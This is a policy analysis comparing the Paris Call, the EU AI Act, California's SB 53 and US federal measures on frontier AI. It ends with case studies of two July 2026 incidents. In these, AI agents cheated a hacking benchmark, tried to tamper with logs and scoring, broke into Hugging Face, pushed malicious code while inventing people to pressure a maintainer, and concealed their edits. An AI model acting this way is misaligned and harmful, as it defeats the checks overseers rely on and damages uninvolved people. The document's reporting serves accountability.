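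These accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a genuine rule about sensitive information, and an employee can break it while trying to tell an evaluator something important. Much depends on three things the public knows too little to judge: what the researchers passed on, whether the rule left them another way to do it, and whether OpenAI would have punished the same breach in a less awkward context.

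The Paris promise would probably not have helped the three much. Only governments made it, and the three's own government did not sign. A French or British official could take a confidential call from a researcher in San Francisco, but could not stop an American employer from firing the caller. Governments can promise a channel, but removing the fear of retaliation requires employment law that applies to the employer.

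The channels would also lead to governments, while the dispute was about an independent evaluator. The signatories encouraged companies to work with outside evaluators and governments to listen to employees, but they wrote nothing about what an employee may tell an evaluator. This question is likely to come up often, since METR is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. A clear rule would protect both the researchers and the company's secrets.

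Companies were more cautious than governments on this subject. Frontier developers recognised only the importance of "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". OpenAI could sign this without changing its policies or admitting it had done anything wrong in October.

### The six questions

| Question | Common evaluation | Accountability | Incident alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Policy makers, researchers and developers together | Everyone on standards; developers on disclosure, outside evaluation and shutdown; policy makers on liability | Everyone on alerts; policy makers on whistleblowers |
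| What must they do? | Build a framework, publish findings, create a repository | Comply with standards, disclose risks, support evaluation, be able to shut models down | Share information, warn early, offer safe channels |
| By when? | No date | "Across the model lifecycle" | "Timely" |
| To what standard? | Common standards still to come | Whatever national authorities have set | "Serious" incidents, with no shared classification yet |
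| Who checks? | No answer | National authorities and independent evaluators | No answer |
| What follows if they fail? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The accountability column is the best of the three, and the answer there to "who checks?" is better than anything the companies accepted at Seoul. The declaration is weak on timing, even though its signatories stressed the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". They could easily have promised a repository within six months.

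### Who stayed out

Stanciuc and Scott both point out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Scott questions how effective the commitments can be without them, especially without the two countries leading the race to develop AI. Scott also says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The American absence is the easiest to understand, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Washington had rejected new global governance at the Security Council in September. At the end of that month, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The administration probably preferred getting promises from companies at home to signing a text that mentions oversight by other countries' authorities, but it did not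 give this as a reason for staying out of the Paris Call.

China's reasons are also guesswork. Its ambassador had warned at the Security Council against exclusive groups in technology, and China may have seen the declaration, which Western leaders had mostly drafted with Western companies, as the work of such a group.

It is harder to explain why Google and Meta did not sign. Both had signed the Seoul commitments. Following their home government cannot be the whole reason, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have the same one and signed anyway. Meta has long disliked the idea of a separate tester in every country, which the clause on national authorities could lead to, but that objection dates from 2024, and Google did not publicly share it at the time.

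Amazon and xAI are not on the lists either. In all, fifteen of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul are missing, as are several governments that might easily have joined. Germany did not sign, although it had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier and the German developer Black Forest Labs signed in Paris. Italy, where Domyn is based, is also missing.

The gaps among companies matter most for promises that take money or time to keep. If OpenAI delays a model so that outsiders can finish testing it, Google can use those weeks to win customers. The signatories tried to limit this burden with qualifiers, which make the promise easier to sign but also weaken it.

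### Whether the Call has teeth

The best-known criticism came from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris think tank that works to prevent major risks from AI. Stanciuc reported CeSIA's complaint that the Call is too weak to be effective, and also noted that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk.

CeSIA was always likely to think so. In *CV Segerie 2026*, its director, Segerie (2026), describes a team of seven whose international work consists of the Red Lines initiative for binding agreements. A non-binding declaration without limits falls short of that almost by definition. In February the group had responded to the New Delhi declaration with a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). CeSIA is still willing to work with institutions. Segerie contributed to all three rounds of the European Union's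 code of practice for general-purpose AI and is one of the official evaluators for the EU's AI Office until 2028.

Critics are right that a company that breaks every promise it made in Paris faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and many of the promises are too vague for a breach to cause even embarrassment. But the criticism is a little unfair to the clauses on disclosure and shutdown. These are specific enough for critics to quote against a signatory that released a frontier model without disclosing its capabilities to anyone, or that admitted it had no way to pause a training run.

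Macron argued for the Call by saying that the people who build AI and the people who govern it have to act together, and he wanted everyone's commitment to guarantee safety. He wrote on X that AI was advancing very fast and already posed "real risks to our collective security". According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he presented the outcome as better independent and public assessments, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

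Governments writing alone can demand mandatory testing, as the Call for Control did, but without the companies' agreement. Altman and Amodei signed a text that includes a sentence about oversight by national authorities, which makes it harder for their companies to oppose such oversight later. When a signatory's parliament debates a testing law, ministers can quote the companies' own promise. The signatories may also have accepted softer wording to get those signatures.

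But Macron made the outcome sound firmer than it is, as Rishi Sunak had at Bletchley. He wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", although some participants did not sign. He also presented public, independent assessment as a commitment but left out the qualifier "where appropriate". On accountability he used the French verb *responsabiliser*, which can mean holding people to account but often means only making them aware of their responsibilities. The second meaning is closer to what the signatories did.

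### From Paris to Manchester

Most of the follow-up so far has come from Britain. On the evening of the signing, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that the British government still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. On 30 November Burnham made the plan more definite and said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), he wants a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

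All three have a counterpart in the Paris Call, but a G20 compact would have to win over the United States and China, the two governments whose absence most weakened the Call. If it did, the qualifiers might matter less, because a cautious company would no longer risk losing customers to a rival with no obligations.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will put international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. The government does plan new cybersecurity reviews and legislation, according to EconoTimes. But the Paris signatories promised strict compliance with standards set by national authorities, and Britain wants to wait for international standards before it legislates on AI. If other governments reason the same way, they will delay the national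 standards that the Paris commitment depends on.

The wait could be long. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico on 4 December, describes the plan as resting on four principles of oversight and facing American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from large technology companies. There are also internal disagreements, and the schedule is very tight. The headline calls the project a "coalition of the willing", which would describe the Paris signatories better than an agreement among the whole G20. Burnham may have to choose between a compact that the United States and China will sign and one that places greater demands on developers than the Paris text did.

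## Where similar duties became law: the European Union, California and the US government

The Paris Call's signatories promised to comply strictly with any safety standards national authorities have set. The European Union and California had already set some. Their laws require developers of the largest models to write a safety framework and report serious incidents, much as companies had promised in declarations, and regulators can fine developers that don't. The US federal government has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models immediately.

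### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications, and another for the general-purpose models on which such systems run. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if it is comparably capable.

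A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but they have the same duties under the Act as OpenAI, which did.

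These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

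The Commission uses those powers through its AI Office. The Commission says the office can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the company withdraw or recall it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

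### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code with companies and other interested groups, and the Commission approved it. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code and following it. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way.

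Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Mistral AI never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but by signing the Code it has accepted a very similar task.

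The safety and security chapter closely resembles the Seoul commitments. Each signatory writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers, based largely on what a model can do, and states which risks it would accept. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining its tests and safeguards.

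The Seoul text left outside evaluation optional, but the Code requires a company to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

Companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did after Seoul, but they now have to defend the decision to a regulator that can order changes. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to stop, but as a signatory of the Code it must still judge the risk acceptable before it releases a model in Europe. If Anthropic justified a release mainly by pointing to careless competitors, the AI Office could reject the argument, a power no government had over the Seoul promises.

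### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it was holding with developers before August 2026. It says it may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

The office is small for its job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

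The first public sign of enforcement came in October, when Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen announced at a summit in Dublin that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the requests concerned incidents in which the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

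In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to support the rest of the Commission's powers too, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

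The Commission was still gathering information in late November, which was not especially slow for a regulator that had held its powers for less than four months. Under the Act, it can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information, whereas the OECD does not check whether answers to its Hiroshima questionnaire are true.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

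Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the main duties in California's law. A large developer must publish a safety framework with its thresholds for catastrophic risk, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it has assessed the risks of using its models internally. It must not lie about these risks or about whether it follows its framework.

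Several companies missed the Seoul deadline and faced no penalty, but California's law requires large developers to publish a framework. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the framework must cover, among other things, independent assessments, internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law.

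A large developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. This is probably the cleverest part of SB 53, because it makes a company's published promise enforceable without requiring legislators to decide how much hacking ability is too much. But the state cannot punish a company for dropping a threshold if the company publishes the new version with its reasons in time. The state can still punish it for breaking the old version while that version applied.

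The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. A series of violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could hurt its standing with customers and investors. Even so, the fine alone is unlikely to make a company delay a large launch.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. Ten months after the law took effect, the Paris governments promised to do the same. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, so it leaves open what an employee may tell an organisation such as METR, the question at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed.

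### Reporting a serious incident

The Paris signatories left the details of incident reporting open. The two laws define a serious incident, set a deadline and name a recipient, though with rather different results:

| | Paris Call | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | "Serious" incidents, not yet classified | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; probably serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require physical harm |
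| Deadline | "Timely" | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Companies and governments in general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

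The Code sets four deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

Suppose the hospital in the ransomware example is in Lyon. If a patient dies because surgeons cancelled an operation, the developer has ten days to report it. If nobody dies, the two-day limit may not apply, because a hospital that reopens after a week has arguably not suffered irreversible disruption. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would fit better, if it covers breaches that criminals commit with the model's help.

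The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident might not cover a hacked server that still works. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explain that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. The definition includes serious harm to property, but lawyers tend to understand this as damage to physical objects.

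The Commission tried to use its guidelines to fill the gap. They treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, as does the Code. Neither document is legally binding. Bastians and Herbosch think the broader reading is right, because reporting is meant to tell the regulator about risks it cannot see. They concede that the AI Office, and ultimately the EU's courts, would have to agree. It is also less certain that the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally and never places on the EU market.

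This uncertainty has already had an effect. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have concluded that it had no duty to report. If so, it is hard to say with confidence that the company was wrong, which is a serious weakness in a reporting law.

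California's definition is clearer but much narrower. Criminals' use of a model counts only under the category for catastrophic risks, which requires around 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The hospital attack would almost certainly fall below these thresholds. The developer might therefore have five days to report an attack in Lyon to the EU, but no duty to report an identical attack in Fresno to California.

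The law's other categories have similar gaps, according to *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the American legal research institute LawAI. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could steal an unreleased frontier model without the developer having to report it. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard to judge within 15 days.

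A developer that must report an incident under California's SB 53 has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The law does not give the state power to demand a technical investigation afterwards.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California is now suing the company over it. The state's Executive Order N-9-26, issued after the break-in, called for a new definition that would cover such incidents. LawAI wants the law to list events that anyone can recognise, such as a theft of model weights or an autonomous cyberattack, and to require developers to report them whether or not anyone was hurt. It also wants developers to report near misses and the state to have the power to investigate.

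Developers might object that this would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. A list of specific events would limit the number better than a vague duty to report anything worrying, though LawAI's catch-all for near misses would still let in some trivial reports. Bastians and Herbosch suggest encouraging reports by protecting those who make them from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. This protection would probably produce more reports, but it would be hard to defend if a company used it to escape punishment for gross carelessness.

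Under both laws, the report goes to the government, but neither law guarantees that it will reach the next hospital the attackers target. EU regulators may share some information with their American counterparts. California may share reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. The Paris signatories wanted rapid alerts that would stop a danger from spreading, so their text, though vague, is more ambitious on this point than either law.

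### What the computation thresholds catch

Both laws use training computation to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. The figure is easy to write into law, and a developer can estimate it before a model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so the same model can be inside one law and outside the other:

| Operations used in training | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
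|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission may designate the model | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model |

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's totals may not match the law's exactly, but if they do, most of its 2026 models were not frontier models under SB 53.

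Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained one model above the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that it had. But it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents only for its frontier models. If one of its smaller models escaped the company's control and injured someone, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell the state.

In the EU, the outcome depends on exactly how many operations the model used, which Anthropic did not disclose. A model that used "under 10^26" operations could have been above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Leading models of 2026 were probably above it. The Commission could still designate any that were not, based on their capabilities, a power that California lacks.

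Both thresholds weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after roughly 15 months. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without reaching either threshold.

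Outsiders also have difficulty checking the figures. Anthropic said that public estimates of its training computation had typically been too high. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify computation and test results.

One solution, proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), is for laws on frontier AI to cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. LawAI's narrower proposal for California would require a frontier developer to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. This would immediately cover Anthropic's smaller models, but not a new company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as efficiency improves. A law could cover both by combining a rule for large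 developers with a power like the EU's to designate individual models.

### How far the declarations shaped the laws

The laws resemble the declarations, but the official records only partly support the conclusion that the declarations led to them.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Bletchley. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and were already negotiating those rules when governments met at Bletchley. The EU would very probably have regulated these models without any declaration.

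The declarations influenced which AI risks the EU focused on. Recital 110, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, lists dangers identified by "international approaches". The G7 governments had listed the same dangers in very similar words in the Hiroshima code of October 2023, including chain reactions that could affect an entire city. A recital does not create duties, but this one helps regulators and courts interpret "systemic risk". The Act also required the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it arranged the Code of Practice.

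In California, the international declarations seem to have influenced the law through the companies. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three American advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law firm Fisher Phillips says that legislators drafted the bill in line with a policy report for the governor. The bill's findings state that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Several of those companies had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, though Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. The summit helped make frameworks normal across the industry, which made it easier for California to require them.

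### Washington's voluntary framework

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), the US federal order on frontier models that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, mentions none of the declarations. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

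The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of how well they can hack. Training computation does not matter, so a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could qualify. This avoids the main weakness of the two laws, but developers cannot read the standard in advance. Coverage also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers refuse to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order does not require developers to report incidents.

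The order gives the government tasks of its own, with deadlines. Within 30 days, the federal cybersecurity agency had to issue directives and guidance to make defensive tools easier to obtain, including for rural hospitals. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate fixes. In the hospital example, promptly fixing the remote-access software would help more than reporting the incident afterwards. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital that never gets this help has no claim against the government.

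### The withdrawal of two models

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, Anthropic received a government directive under export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone.

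The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the method revealed a few minor software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

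Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. One commitment, also reported by Fortune, was to give federal authorities Anthropic's frontier models to test before release, a step the June order had made voluntary.

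OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for a directive, and shared their names with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recounts these events in its publication *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the government decide who may use a new model and when.

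Conner's description seems fair for the leading American developers, because a company that has watched the government switch off a rival's best models will find it difficult to refuse a polite request. The administration could answer, accurately but not very convincingly, that the framework remains voluntary and that it has used export controls against one developer and made a request of another.

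By Conner's account, agencies finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, lists unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question became urgent for Britain in September, when the White House asked developers to delay British testing.

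| Question | EU | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, especially large ones | Developers that volunteer; several agencies |
| What must they do? | Assess and reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework, publish model reports, report incidents | Developers give early access; agencies test models and strengthen defences |
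| By when? | Before release and throughout a model's life; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the Code | At each release, every three months and every year; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Up to 30 days before release to partners; 30 or 60 days for agencies' first tasks |
| To what standard? | Risks the company can justify as acceptable | The company's own framework | Classified tests of hacking ability |
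| Who checks? | The AI Office, subject to the EU's courts | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | Federal agencies check models; the order names nobody to check the agencies |
| What follows if they fail? | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of a model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Nothing under the order; in June 2026, export controls |

The US federal government acted faster and more forcefully than the European Union or California. Anthropic lost every customer for its best models for nearly three weeks, which probably frightened other developers more than a Californian fine would. Speed matters if a model is about to help criminals attack hospitals, and the AI Office's dialogues would be a poor response in that case.

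Most critics accept that a government may need this power but object to how Washington used it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration's long feud with Anthropic was the real motive. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

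Such a process would give the government duties as well as power. It would have to publish its criteria, give reasons when it blocks a model and defend them in court. The European Commission already has to do much of this because developers can challenge its decisions in EU courts. In the United States, the main export-control statute exempts most such decisions from the usual form of court review. Conner wants Congress to give the president clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Early bills on the subject include the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

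## Who owed what in two incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests twice attacked people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the first case, OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face. In the second, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the test, and an Anthropic model tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

The Bletchley texts, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, and the EU's and California's laws already existed in July 2026, though the European Commission could not enforce the EU law's duties for models until 2 August. The Call for Control and the Paris Call came later.

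### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, a test environment isolated from other computers. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's summary of the findings adds that the agents found a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

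OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face was a bystander under either account. At least one agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part.

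OpenAI announced the break-in to Hugging Face's servers on 21 July. Intruders had been inside for days, and Hugging Face had to trace what they did there, but nobody seems to have been physically hurt.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist had spent six days at OpenAI. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out.

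METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* covers events from 26 June to 13 July but concentrates on the last week, which OpenAI had defined as the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR took no payment for the work, so the public has a fairly independent account of what the agents did. But the public has no such account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand or how well they responded, which matters more for deciding whether the company failed in its duties.

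A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after severe incidents. Anthropic agreed to better terms without such a law after a misconfiguration let Claude models onto the internet during its own tests. It agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

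### What the texts required of OpenAI and the others

OpenAI was both developer and evaluator, so it owed whatever the texts required of either.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Make its models safe (Bletchley); test in secure environments (Hiroshima); write a safety framework (Seoul) and follow it (Seoul, California); report on the risks of internal use (California) | No specific duty to watch or stop the test | "Work towards" reporting incidents (Hiroshima); tell the public how it keeps its commitments (Seoul); report a serious incident, if the law covers this one (EU) |
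| US government | Set the overall framework; see that outsiders evaluate models (Bletchley) | No specific duty | No specific duty to investigate |
| Hugging Face | No duty specific to frontier AI incidents | None | None |

Afterwards, OpenAI did several of the things the texts called for. It published an account of what happened and let outsiders examine part of the evidence, and it says it notified the affected organisations. No declaration set a deadline for any of this.

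OpenAI clearly fell short of the Hiroshima code on secure testing, because an environment is not secure if hundreds of agents can work together to attack another company from it. But the G7 governments had only called on companies to follow the code. OpenAI reported on its practices under the code in 2025, but this was not a promise to follow every part of it.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its Seoul commitments. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. If the agents' models were below that level, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, OpenAI could argue that the framework did not require it to safeguard them during an internal test. This technical defence would also show that the framework had missed a serious danger.

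OpenAI also had a binding agreement with California. Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Whether OpenAI breached the agreement depends partly on what the committee knew about this test and how it responded.

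The American government had not finished its part either. Agencies were still designing the voluntary framework from the June executive order, and that framework might not have covered a company's internal experiments.

Other failures breached no text because none covered them. None of the declarations required a developer to monitor a hacking test as it ran, stop it at the first sign of an escape or warn the victim within a set time. California's law required a report on a loss of control only if somebody died or was injured. No declaration specified who should pay for Hugging Face's investigation.

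### An Anthropic model attacks outsiders during a British test

The second incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by giving seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

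In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

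The institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the attacks began, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and then published its first report on 4 August. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to warn the users they had contacted.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so this was not an escape. It had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Both were common practice, because a test with the filters on measures the filters as well as the model. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

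| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute, as evaluator | No rule on containment in the declarations | No specific duty to watch or stop the test | Share results with other countries where this is safe (Bletchley) |
| Anthropic | Make its model safe; let the institute test new models (Bletchley) | None for a test it was not running | "Work towards" reporting incidents and share information (Hiroshima) |
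| The rest of the British government | Set the overall framework and standards (Bletchley) | None | None |
| The maintainer and GitHub | None | None | None |

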